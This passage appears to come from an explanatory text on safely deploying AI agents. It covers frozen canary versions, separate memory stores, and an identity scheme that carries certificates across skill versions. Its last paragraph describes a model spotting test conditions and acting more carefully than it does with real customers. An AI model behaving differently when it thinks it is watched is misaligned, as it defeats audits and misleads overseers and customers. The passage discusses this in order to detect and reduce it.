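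If somebody discovers an attack that works on the agent, the operator has to fix the frozen version immediately and restart the canary. Memory is harder to freeze, because an agent that can't take notes may do its work badly. The shop could give the canary a copy of the existing notes, let it write new ones in a separate store, and review those before the permanent version can read them.

An agent's identity can also stay the same while the agent changes. *ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) calculates a robot's identity from the names of its skills, not their version numbers, so that the robot doesn't have to be certified again for every canary. A robot with a new version of "grasp" therefore keeps its old certificate. The identity stayed the same in all 100 simulated canaries, as designed. This makes records easier to follow, but it doesn't show that the new version is as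 safe as the one the inspectors approved. Operators that use such a scheme should also log the version numbers.

Even an exact copy of the agent may behave differently in a test and in production. The model may detect signs of a test, such as invented customer names or a payment system that never sends money, and act more carefully than it would with real customers. Freezing the version doesn't prevent this, because the inputs still differ. The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by using real past conversations, and can compare the agent's behaviour in the audit and the canary. If the agent proposes twice as many refunds for similar cases once it is live, the audit results no longer describe its behaviour. This comparison will miss rare actions that the model takes only when it detects no test, and a canary would have to run for a long time to find them.
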